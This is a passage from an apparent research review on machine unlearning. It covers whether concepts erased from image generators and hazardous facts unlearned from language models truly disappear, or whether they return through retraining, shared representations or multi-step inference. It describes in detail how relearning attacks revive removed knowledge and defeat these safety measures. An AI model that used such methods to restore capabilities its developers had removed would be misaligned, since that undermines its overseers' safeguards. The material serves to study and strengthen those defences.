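The detector could also detect a concept when an image showed only part of it. Some images had cat fur but no cat. In many of the successful bicycle images, repeated frames filled the picture and the intended person was missing. Human judges found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 sampled cat images, compared with 1 of 20 for the random direction.

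The largest difficulty is that the direction carries information from the original model. If a cat appears, the erased model may have kept its concept of a cat, or the direction may have supplied it. Two results suggest that the direction supplied at least part of it. The direction could bring out the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. And when the team built directions from features that the erasure had left alone, the concept returned in 4% of tests on average, compared with 22% for features that the erasure had weakened. So the audit restored a signal that the erasure had removed.

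However, the team added the same "cat" direction at every point in the picture and at every step, so the direction could hardly specify where a cat's ears and paws should go in a new scene. The erased model must have contributed most of the drawing. It may have used intact knowledge of cats, or features such as fur, whiskers and four-legged bodies that it also uses for other animals. Shi and colleagues leave open how much information about the erased concept remains.

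### Why objects and styles differ

The test that made Monet's style look successfully removed may have been the wrong one for styles. Shi and colleagues brought back the brushwork of Monet, Van Gogh and Kirchner with a direction that was not limited to 30 features. On average, this dense direction restored styles in 37% of tests, compared with 24% for the sparse one, but it restored objects in 20%, compared with 68%. A few features seem to be enough to produce an object, while a painting style depends on small changes to many.

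This would make sense if a style combined ordinary properties, such as soft edges, pale colours and visible strokes. But an elementary style could also need many dictionary features if the autoencoder had never learned a dedicated feature for it. The explanation also doesn't work for copyrighted characters and logos, which returned in 17% of tests with the sparse direction and 4% with the dense one.

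Styles are also harder to measure than objects. With nothing erased, the original model's Monet pictures passed the detector's test only 47% of the time, while its pictures of objects always passed. The detector for Seurat was too lenient. When the team gave it "a pointillist painting" as an alternative label, the recovery rate after ESD-x fell from 94% to 19%, although most of the original model's Seurat pictures still counted as Seurats. The recovered pictures mainly had Seurat's dots, a harmless part of his style, and largely lacked the rest of it.

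Other tests recovered erased styles without special difficulty. Reversed training returned Van Gogh's style to its original score after ESD. After UCE, his style reappeared when the original model had completed only 5 of the 50 steps. The low rates in SAE-Audit are therefore better evidence about which directions revive a style than about whether the erasure removed it.

### Do harmless relatives help a concept return?

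*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to making the composition claim. It argues that an erased concept is easy to relearn partly because the model keeps harmless concepts related to it. For instance, a model that can no longer draw nudity still has a concept of skin.

Their evidence comes from retraining erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 steps, either on harmless pictures or on pictures of the erased kind. The original model produced nudity for 97% of the test prompts. The table gives this share after erasure and after each kind of retraining, with and without a defence the team developed. SDD trains the model to treat the unwanted prompt as if it were empty.

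| | Erased | Then harmless pictures | Then nude pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3% | 14.8% | 34.5% |
| ESD-u with defence | 0.0% | 4.2% | 26.1% |
| SDD | 1.4% | 18.3% | 54.2% |
| SDD with defence | 0.0% | 7.8% | 48.6% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 26.8% | 36.6% |
| UCE with defence | 1.4% | 4.2% | 25.4% |
| RECE | 4.9% | 7.8% | 22.5% |
| RECE with defence | 4.2% | 5.6% | 13.4% |

The test with harmless pictures is more revealing because the pictures contained no nudity, so it can't have reintroduced the concept. The increases are modest, but they appear for every method. Lu and colleagues' extra-noise test also supplied no pictures of the target, and concepts still returned. Its rates are inflated because the team kept the best match from several attempts. When Shi and colleagues counted single attempts in a similar test, only 4% succeeded. Still, the tests themselves are unlikely to account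 for every return.

Telling an intact concept from a rebuilt one is much harder. As with any benign relearning, training on harmless pictures may have removed a block on an intact concept of nudity, or it may have helped the model rebuild the concept by recombining skin and bodies. Gao and colleagues offer the second account as part of the explanation but don't test it. One test would be to weaken the concept of skin and check whether nudity then returns more slowly. None of these audits includes a model trained from the start without the erased concept.

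The defence makes use of the supposed link between the concepts. Let g_f be the gradient of the model's error on the erased concept, and g_r the gradient of its error on the concepts it should keep. If someone retrains the model on the erased concept with a small step of size τ, the error on the other concepts changes by about

−τ g_f · g_r.

When the two gradients point in similar directions, relearning nudity also improves the model's pictures of people. The defence simulates this retraining in advance and pushes the gradients towards opposite directions, so that relearning the erased concept damages the related ones. It also shrinks g_f, the gradient for relearning the erased concept, which slows relearning. Retraining on harmless pictures does not cause this damage, and the defended models draw ordinary pictures about as well as the undefended ones.

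To see the damage happen, the team retrained a defended model on nude pictures and prompted it with "woman" after each step. After the first step, the picture had no human features. Over the next eleven, women gradually reappeared, though the quality stayed low. The result shows that the defence can tie two concepts together, but it is not evidence that the original model built nudity out of its concept of a woman, because the defence created the tie. The protection is also temporary, because the training that brings back nudity also repairs the damaged concept. With SDD, 300 steps of training on nude pictures brought nudity back almost as often with the defence as without it.

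## Relearning tests on language models

Suppose a developer makes a language model forget that the World Health Organization began in 1948. Another team then trains the model on the dates of other events, and it answers 1948 again. The new material didn't contain or imply that date, so the model must have retained it. Dates are therefore better test material than cats or painting styles, because a language model that has lost a date cannot rebuild it from harmless parts.

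### Independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this reasoning into a test. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the original model and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer only if the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero:

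I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

If the true date had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from the random variation in any training run.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. They make a model unlearn a set of independent facts, chosen so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Retraining should bring back the remaining facts if unlearning hid all the facts in the same way, but it can't if unlearning removed them.

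The test was applied to Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from unrelated groups of MMLU subjects, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and the birthdays of invented people, which the model first had to learn. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

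Retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on everything the model had learned in its original training, measured against the original model after the same retraining. This slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that guesses among four options also gets some answers right. If the original model scored 75%, a model that had lost everything would still show a recovery rate of 33%, and a rate of 88% would mean that retraining had restored about 82% of the accuracy above chance. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining restored most of the forgotten dates.

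The results differed for the invented birthdays. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but after the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by a short course of extra training are stored more superficially in the model and are easier to remove. If so, benchmarks that use invented facts make unlearning look more robust than it is. The birthdays were still useful as a control. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so training on some birthdays taught it almost nothing about the others.

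The test is better at detecting hidden knowledge than at confirming that knowledge was removed. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by teaching a model people's birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then training the second half to hide some of the birthdays and keep others. Accuracy was 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the rest. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%, although it's unclear how well this artificial case represents hiding that arises naturally.

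### Why unlearning Paris affects Madrid

Deeb and Roger showed that knowledge survives unlearning, but they did not explain why retraining on other facts revives it. Sondej and Yang propose a cause in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" in many ways. It could lose the fact itself, the concept of a capital, or the rule that an answer follows "is". They argue that ordinary unlearning does some of each but mostly damages general representations like the last two, and that later training on almost anything similar repairs them.

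Their main illustration compares changes to the weights of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. They computed the change that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" and compared it with the changes that would unlearn other sentences. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two changes point in the same direction, not how much accuracy the model loses. The similarity was 84% for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", around 8% for more distant facts, such as that diamond contains carbon, and −1% for "The library is quiet".

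The same fact about France scored only 54% in German and 4% in Portuguese. The update had more in common with a different fact in the same English sentence than with the same fact in another language, which means much of what the model was unlearning had little to do with France.

To connect this damage with relearning, Sondej and Yang did 50 unlearning runs and retrained the model the same way after each. They divided each run at the point where the model's loss (its prediction error) on general text had risen by 0.1%. Retraining reversed much of the unlearning done after that point, but didn't raise accuracy above the level it had reached by then. Deeb and Roger had allowed a 5% fall in performance on retained material, which might explain why so little of their unlearning lasted.

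The threshold is approximate. Sondej and Yang found it by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, and other models or data might need a different one. The runs also show only that general damage and fragility are correlated, since a run that has passed the threshold has usually changed the model more in every respect. A better test of the diagnosis is to leave the general representations alone from the start and see whether the unlearning lasts.

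### Filtering out what facts have in common

Their method does this by filtering each update before applying it. A layer's weight update is the product of the activation that enters the layer and the gradient that comes back to it, which indicates how the layer's output should change. Both contain a great deal that is common to many texts. The method takes the average activation and the principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and subtracts them:

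a_pure = a′ − Σ (a′ · vₖ) vₖ.

Here a′ is the activation with its component along the average direction removed, and the v's are the leading principal components. The method filters the gradient in the same way, and the product of the two filtered vectors gives the update. Nobody has to specify which representations are harmless, because the method treats common ones as irrelevant. It applies the filter to an objective that pushes the outputs of the model's MLP modules, where researchers think most factual knowledge is stored, away from their original values.

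Sondej and Yang tested the new method on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. Following Deeb and Roger, they retrained the model on some facts and tested it on others. The strongest baseline was Circuit Breakers, which disrupts activations on harmful text. Measured after retraining, the new method reduced accuracy 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity.

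These ratios are so large because Circuit Breakers had almost no lasting effect. Accuracy can't fall by much more than 40 points before it reaches the level of guessing, so a ratio of 80 implies that Circuit Breakers lastingly lowered it by about half a point. The claim of thirty times less disruption partly reflects the rules of the comparison. Sondej and Yang stopped their own method when general loss had risen by 0.1% but allowed the rivals a rise of 3%, because no rival lowered accuracy by more than one point under the stricter limit.

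In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran the method on the same model and reported figures that are easier to interpret. They also added a second filter, which removes the leading directions from the unlearning objective itself. The table shows accuracy on the test facts and on MMLU, where the original model scored 65.1%.

| | Original | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU after unlearning |
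|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, no filter | 57.6% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| Cybersecurity, Sondej and Yang's filter | 57.6% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| Cybersecurity, both filters | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| Biology, no filter | 64.0% | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| Biology, Sondej and Yang's filter | 64.0% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| Biology, both filters | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |
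| Dates, no filter | 68.4% | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| Dates, Sondej and Yang's filter | 68.4% | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| Dates, both filters | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

Without the filters, the model regained nearly all its knowledge of cybersecurity and biology, whereas with both it stayed close to guessing and its general knowledge hardly suffered. The objective is the same throughout, so the filters account for the difference. Some of the remaining recovery in cybersecurity may be good guessing. Sondej and Yang noticed that on questions where retraining raised accuracy, the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions, though they had only 28 questions to compare.

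Xiao and colleagues also measured the repair directly. After ordinary gradient ascent, retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along the leading directions and much less of the change along minor ones. Their theory, which simplifies training to a linear process, predicts that the share of a change that retraining reverses after t steps is about

1 − exp(−cσ²t),

where σ² is the variance of activations along the direction and c is a constant. Directions that many texts use therefore recover first. To check that the choice of directions mattered, the team replaced the leading directions in the second filter with an equal number of middling or random ones. Accuracy on cybersecurity after retraining was then about 37%, the same as without the second filter.

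These results support the weak version of the composition claim, at least for facts. The shared parts explain why ordinary unlearning is fragile. But if a fact consisted only of shared parts, a method that spared them would have left the fact intact, and instead accuracy fell almost to chance. In the Paris example, the specific part might be the link between the concepts. A model can have the concepts of France, capitals and Paris without knowing that Paris is the capital of France, so that link has to be stored somewhere.

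However, "specific" here means specific to individual facts. The filter removes whatever the unlearning texts have in common, including anything common to all dangerous biology, so a developer has to supply the facts to be unlearned. Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection would need orders of magnitude more facts than WMDP contains, and experts would have to prepare them carefully because the collection itself would be hazardous.

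Resistance to retraining also doesn't prove that the facts are gone. An edit tailored to each fact is the kind that might hide facts one at a time, which Deeb and Roger's test could miss. Their artificial example gives only some reason to expect that retraining would expose such hiding. The results are better evidence that a developer can target a fact separately than that the fact is gone from the weights.

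### Shared topic or shared sentence form

The most intuitive rival to Sondej and Yang's explanation is that unlearned material returns when the model is trained on related text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which a model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel. The model reproduced the passage after training on general descriptions of the characters that didn't include it. Hu and colleagues later built a benchmark with retraining texts of high, medium and low relevance, and reported that more relevant texts restored more of the unlearned material.

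Yoon and colleagues found two problems with that comparison. The sets of texts differed in size, so a model trained once through a larger set received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When they gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the best result, most of the advantage of relevant texts disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum") did about as well as text about Harry Potter. But the score measures overlap in wording with the original model's answers, so it could rise just because a damaged model is writing normal sentences again.

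They propose that what matters is the form of the sentences. To separate form from topic, they used a benchmark of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each. A model unlearned ten of the authors, and the test was whether it could again give their full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, but of different authors. The team measured similarity between two sentences as

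1 − d / (length of the longer sentence),

where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other. By this measure the questions about other authors were much closer to the test questions, at 0.45 compared with 0.23.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the model never recovered the names when trained on questions about the same authors, but it recovered them within a few updates when trained on questions about different authors. This happened even though the first set included the forgotten names. The training text could state that a particular author was born in Kuwait City, and the model still wouldn't name that author when asked who was born there.

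The names returned because the answers all began in nearly the same way ("The full name of the author is ..."), and gradient ascent raised the model's error on this standard wording more than on the names themselves. Training on other authors' names restored the wording, which also brought back the forgotten names. The team then reworded the questions in the forget set in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning, the names no longer returned, and the model also did better on the authors it was supposed to keep, averaging 0.31 instead of 0.16.

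This is strong evidence about a benchmark with very uniform questions, but the model learned the facts through extra training, and Deeb and Roger found that unlearning can behave differently on facts learned that way. Sentence form also explains only part of Deeb and Roger's results. Their retraining and test questions had the same format, but the model had unlearned the facts from ordinary sentences, so the retraining wasn't simply repairing the wording that unlearning had suppressed. Standard wording seems more likely to be one of the general representations that Sondej and Yang mean. That would also explain why the update for Paris was closer to the update for Madrid than to the update for Paris in German.

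### Neurons that suppress

Unlearning might also leave all the original machinery in place and add something that works against it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this with a score for how much each neuron, meaning a single number in an activation, contributes to the answer:

A = h × ∂P/∂h.

Here h is the neuron's value and P is the probability of the right answer. A positive score means the neuron raises that probability, and a negative score means the neuron lowers it. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive scores should shrink. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned facts about celebrities, the negative scores mostly grew in magnitude by more than the positive scores shrank. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible for this growth "spurious unlearning neurons".

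The score multiplies a neuron's value by a slope, so it is only a local estimate and could differ from the actual effect of silencing the neuron. A more convincing test is to prevent the opposition from growing. The team added a penalty for this growth to ordinary gradient ascent with a retain term, then retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts. The Llama model recovered 48% of the other facts without the penalty and 15% with it. A Qwen model of similar size recovered 28% without it and 5% with it. When the retraining used three tenths of the facts, the penalty still made a large difference for Llama (55% without it, 14% with it) but a smaller one for Qwen (43% without it, 29% with it).

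The team treats 33% as the level of random guessing on this benchmark, so the smaller recoveries mean little. These include most of the recoveries after retraining on general instructions unrelated to the facts, where the Llama models regained between 13% and 33%. Suppressing neurons also can't fully explain the recoveries, because one existing method, negative preference optimisation, resisted retraining nearly as well on Llama without the penalty, with 18% recovered.

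Both accounts could be true. Unlearning could damage general representations and also add neurons that oppose the answer, and retraining could undo both. The experiment doesn't show how the model had stored the facts.

### How far the weights move

Perhaps unlearning leaves the model's weights too close to the original. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied this in image classifiers, where they could choose exactly which examples the model unlearned. Accuracy on the forgotten examples was around 50% after unlearning, and rose to nearly 100% after further training on the retained examples alone. They found that two measurements predict how well a model resists this recovery. The first is the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and the second is whether a straight path between the two sets of weights passes only through models that still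 work well.

A language model can recover in the same way from much worse damage. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and code in 100 successive requests. Accuracy on the removed text fell from 78.9% to zero. They then retrained the model on removed, retained or unrelated text, using at most as much text as they had removed. The table shows accuracy on the removed text.

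| Retraining text | 10% of forget set's size | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 67.3% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| Retained | 0.1% | 11.2% | 45.2% | 75.9% |
| Unrelated | 0.0% | 6.5% | 38.8% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text could hardly have taught the model those abstracts. But gradient ascent on this scale also ruins a model's general abilities. In a slightly gentler run, accuracy on retained text fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and retraining restored it. A model that had never seen these abstracts and programs would do fairly well on them, since it would know the language they use. Much of the recovered accuracy may therefore reflect general ability rather than memory of the removed text, as Sondej and Yang's account would predict.

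According to Xu and colleagues, such a collapse can be reversible because small changes to the weights, especially near the output, can ruin a model's answers while leaving its internal representations nearly intact. Larger changes accumulate across the layers and distort the representations. With a learning rate several times higher, accuracy on the removed text fell to zero and retraining on that text raised it only to 2.1%, but the model lost the retained text as well. The team came closest to lasting, targeted forgetting with a method that changes only influential weights. Accuracy on the removed text fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5% after training on unrelated text. However, accuracy on the retained text fell by 14 points, and the team didn't retrain that model on the removed text, which had been the most effective way to restore the others.

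Distance has an obvious weakness as an explanation, which is that randomly scrambling a model would also move its weights a long way. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested it on 30 unlearned language models that still worked properly. They compared distance with a score for which weights had changed. Let D hold the squared change in each weight, F how much each weight matters for the forgotten material relative to the retained material, and R the reverse. The score is

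cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

which is high when the changes fall mainly on weights that matter more for the forgotten material. On a scale where −1 would be a perfect prediction of resistance to retraining, distance scored −0.36 and the new measure −0.78. When the team left out the models made with their own unlearning method, distance fell to −0.10 and the new measure stayed at −0.74.

That unlearning method sets to zero the weights that matter most for the forgotten material and least for the rest. In a model with three billion parameters, it changed the weights less than an earlier pruning method did, yet less than half as much of the forgotten material came back after retraining. However, it damages other abilities more than Sondej and Yang's filter does. On a larger Qwen model, it cut accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and training on retained material didn't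 reverse the drop, but the MMLU score fell from 78.8% to 66.8%.

Chen and colleagues explain that training can alter a weight only if the training text activates its input, so a change to weights that are active only on forgotten material survives training on anything else. This fits Sondej and Yang's results well, but it also makes survival weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed, because a block on those weights would survive too, even if the knowledge behind it were intact.

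Their experiments also include a control that most relearning tests lack, a reference model that had never learned the forgotten authors. They retrained this model and the unlearned models on a mixture of forgotten and retained material about the invented authors, then scored how much of the forgotten answers each model could reproduce. The reference model's score rose only from 0.064 to 0.071, while the score of a model unlearned with RMU rose from 0.105 to 0.742 and that of one unlearned with gradient ascent rose from 0.086 to 0.401. So the retraining was far too brief to teach the answers from scratch, and the unlearned models must have kept most of what they needed.

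### Skills that take several steps

Nearly all these experiments test short facts, and most use multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger left the skill-based questions out of their version of WMDP, and Sondej and Yang also dropped every question whose answer had 60 characters or more. The question format matters even for facts. Sondej and Yang found that when training directly lowers the probability of the right answer, a model can stop producing that answer but still recognise it in a list.

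These tests don't cover skills because their logic doesn't extend to them. Deeb and Roger point out that coding can't easily be divided into independent parts, since training a model on some programming tasks improves it at others, even ones it has never seen. The same would be true of any capability that is only a combination of benign features, so its return with retraining would not prove that it had survived unlearning. Tests with independent facts work only when the target contains something specific to remove, so their support for the weak version doesn't extend to capabilities that may contain no such thing.

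Xu and colleagues provide a rare test on multi-step reasoning. They made a Qwen model unlearn a collection of mathematical problems, then tested it on GSM8K, a benchmark of multi-step, school-level word problems. After six unlearning requests with gradient ascent, its score fell from 80.1% to zero. Retraining on the removed problems raised it to 83.2%, slightly above its original score. After 100 requests at a somewhat higher learning rate, the score was again zero, but retraining had no effect.

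The first result suggests that the skill survived, since so little retraining probably couldn't teach a model to solve word problems from nothing. But part of the change in score may have come from how the model presents its answers. Another unlearning method raised the model's score on MATH, a harder benchmark, from 9.0% to 21.5%, and unlearning mathematics is unlikely to have made the model better at it. Neither result shows whether a developer could remove one mathematical skill and keep the others, because gradient ascent removed the ability to solve even school-level problems.

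## Rebuilding removed facts by reasoning from what remains

Even after a developer completely deletes a fact from a model, the model may still be able to infer it from other facts. For example, it might work out that Paris is the capital of France from what it knows about the Eiffel Tower. This can happen however the model stored the deleted fact, because the model combines the remaining facts when someone asks the question.

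Relearning tests aren't designed to detect this, since Deeb and Roger chose facts that don't help in guessing one another. The model also needs no retraining to make the deduction, only a question that leads it through the right steps. Whether the deleted fact counts as removed also depends on the standard used. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, the fact about Paris is still present, because weights that record the facts about the tower carry information about it. The usual gold standard is a model that never saw the deleted fact. Such a model could make the same deduction, so an unlearned model that makes it would still pass.

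### Deducing a family relation

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, built a test from invented families. In one of their examples, a developer wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. The test includes the rule

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y).

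Putting Camila for X, Xavier for Z and Wyatt for Y gives back the deleted fact. (The rule ignores stepchildren, so in a real family the conclusion would be likely but not certain.)

To block this deduction, the developer has to delete one of the two supporting facts as well. Either will do, but the one chosen may itself follow from other facts, and then those routes need blocking too. Let K be the facts the model knew, R the rules, U the facts that unlearning removed, and Ω(K∖U, R) everything that the rules can derive from the rest. Wu and colleagues say that a method has deeply unlearned a fact k if

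k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

Blocking every route to a single family relation can mean removing more than ten facts. There are usually several minimal sets, which are sets that block every route only if all their facts are removed. The team measures success by recall, the largest share of any one minimal set that the method removed.

The researchers trained four language models on 400 family relations and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then made the models unlearn 55 of the relations, one at a time. The table shows the share of other facts that survived when each unlearning method was strong enough to reach a recall of at least 80%. The Who's Harry Potter method steers the model away from words favoured by a copy overtrained on the target.

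| | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimisation | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Even the best combination of method and model lost nearly a quarter of the other facts to unlearn one. With the loss limited to 20%, recall on Llama 3 was 73% for gradient ascent, 48% for the task vector and 44% for negative preference optimisation. The 80% target is lenient, because any recall below 100% leaves at least one route to the deleted fact open. By contrast, gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage.

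Most of this damage wasn't logically necessary. Ten facts are less than 2% of the 700 the models had learned, so a precise method could have blocked every route and kept nearly everything else. The losses came from imprecise methods and fell mainly on facts similar to the target. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relations.

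### Evidence that falls short of proof

Real facts seldom follow from one another by strict rules, but they often make one another likely. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has unlearned the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. It may still retain the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Most people would correctly infer from these that Mount Fuji is a volcano, although the inference isn't certain because meteorites form craters too.

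The team chose 200 facts that each of two models had learned, from a large database built on Wikipedia and similar sources. After unlearning, they questioned each model about related facts and put those it still affirmed into a graph, with its confidence in each. They then had a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, rate from 0 to 5 how well the graph supported the deleted fact. In one case, unlearning had apparently removed the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties, and still identified that company as the building's owner. From these two links, o4-mini inferred that the firm had created the building.

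In most settings, unlearning looked at least 20% less effective when the judge could use the related facts. For one method on a Qwen model, the effectiveness score fell from 0.61 to 0.46, where 1 means that the fact can no longer be inferred at all. Some of the largest percentage drops mean little because the method had hardly worked to begin with, as when a score fell 94%, from 0.18 to 0.01. When a method left at least 80% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged, most of the supporting facts also remained.

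The judge's ratings agreed well with those of three PhD students, and in 50 cases the team inspected, it used only the facts in the graph. But its task was easier than recovering an unknown fact, because it was given the conclusion to look for. For example, if an architect is known for work with a company that owns many buildings, that fact doesn't show which of them the architect designed.

### Deleting the supporting facts as well

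The most recent work on this problem, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), tries to solve it in larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. It tests them on facts from the Harry Potter books, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The method first prompts the model to find chains of facts that lead to the target fact. It also decodes the model's internal activations to find relevant people missing from its answers, which raised the number of valid chains on Gemma from 828 to 1,376. It then looks for a minimum cut, which is the set of facts that breaks every chain when deleted and in which the model has the lowest total confidence.

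The table compares this with deleting only the target facts and with deleting every supporting fact the search found. All three methods used negative preference optimisation with a retain term. The first column shows how far the model's confidence fell in the weakest fact of each chain, on a scale from 0 to 1. A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong.

| | Chains weakened | Answers on nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning benchmark |
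|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen, all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 88% |
| Qwen, minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 89% |
| Gemma, targets only | 0.39 | 93% | 78% |
| Gemma, all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% | 66% |
| Gemma, minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 74% |

The minimum cut worked well on Qwen but much less well on Gemma. The other four unlearning methods preserved fewer of Qwen's nearby facts, between 75% and 78%. When plain gradient ascent was used to delete all the supporting facts, Gemma scored perfectly on forgetting but zero on both nearby facts and reasoning, so the perfect score came from a broken model.

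Even with a perfect minimum cut, stopping a model from inferring that Ron and Ginny are siblings requires deleting something true and harmless about their parents. Better engineering can't avoid this loss. The drawbacks also grow with the number of targets. On Qwen, the average score for weakened chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search may have missed more of the chains for the additional targets, and a single missed chain is enough to recover a fact.

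### Whether the model makes the inference itself

None of these experiments required the unlearned model to do the reasoning. Wu and colleagues applied fixed rules, Wei and colleagues used a stronger model, and the Harry Potter study measured only whether the supporting facts remained. These methods are appropriate if the danger is a person who extracts the facts and combines them, but they provide less evidence about how much the model could help someone who can't do that.

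Having both facts doesn't guarantee that a model will combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models failed two-step questions although they could answer each step separately. Sometimes a model computed the intermediate answer internally, but its later layers didn't use it. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, can avoid this failure by writing down the first answer and continuing from it.

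*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearned models on six kinds of multi-step question. A model may fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality, for instance, but still name the continent that his country is in. Answering that question normally requires the deleted fact as a step, so a right answer suggests that the model still has the fact, not that it has rebuilt it. Unlearning sometimes reduced accuracy less on questions that the model answers by elimination than on other questions, and sometimes more. On Qwen3-32B, one method cut accuracy by 77% on questions that chain facts together and by 32% on elimination. On a smaller Llama model, RMU cut accuracy by 22% on direct questions and by 81% on elimination. A model that does badly on multi-step questions may have lost the fact or some of its ability to reason.

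Researchers now examine a model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning to include preventing indirect reconstruction in the reasoning. *CiPO* (2026) has a language model score how far the reasoning "retains, reconstructs, or hints at" the forgotten knowledge. This score is a sensible measure of leakage, but it can't distinguish remembering from rebuilding because it puts both on one scale.

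The closest measurement on a hazardous subject has the same limitation. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied RMU to an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested it on WMDP questions. In 19.7% of cases, the model's written reasoning still contained relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or supported the right one. The model may have remembered this material or inferred it from ordinary biology. A model that had never learned the hazardous material would presumably rule out some options too, and without testing such a model, we can't tell how much of the 19.7% is reconstruction.

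### Inferring a fact from scattered training data

Models can also put facts together during training. If a developer removes every document that states a dangerous fact, many other documents may still contain hints about it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can combine such hints when no single document gives the answer.

Researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city. They added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't just pick a close neighbour. After training, the model named the right city 56% of the time, with no distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. It could also use what it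 had inferred to answer questions about food in the unnamed city, giving the right dish a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

In other tasks, models learned the bias of a coin from individual flips and the definition of a function from pairs of inputs and outputs. Performance was unreliable, especially when the model had to infer that its training data came from a mixture of two functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to learn this way in cases that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences.

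The task in the city experiment was also easier than rebuilding a body of knowledge would be. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there. It only had to infer that a new label referred to a familiar city, and the five cities are among the most famous in the world. The training data were unusually concentrated, with about 5,000 examples per city and nothing irrelevant mixed in. A dangerous fact that was absent from the model's training data under any name would be harder to infer.

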